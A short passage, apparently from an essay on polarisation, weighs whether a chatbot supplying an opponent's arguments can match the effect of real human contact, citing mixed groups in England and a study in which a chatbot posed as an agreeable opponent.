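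Human contact may be harder to replace than human arguments. The mixed groups in England improved people's feelings about the other party without clearly changing their view of the policy, so a chatbot that supplied all the sceptic's arguments might not have the same effect as dinner with him. A chatbot might still have some of that effect, since the one in Kim and colleagues' study made the other party seem closer when it posed as an agreeable opponent. But an ordinary agreeable chatbot is unlikely to pose as someone from the other side unless Nadia asks it to.
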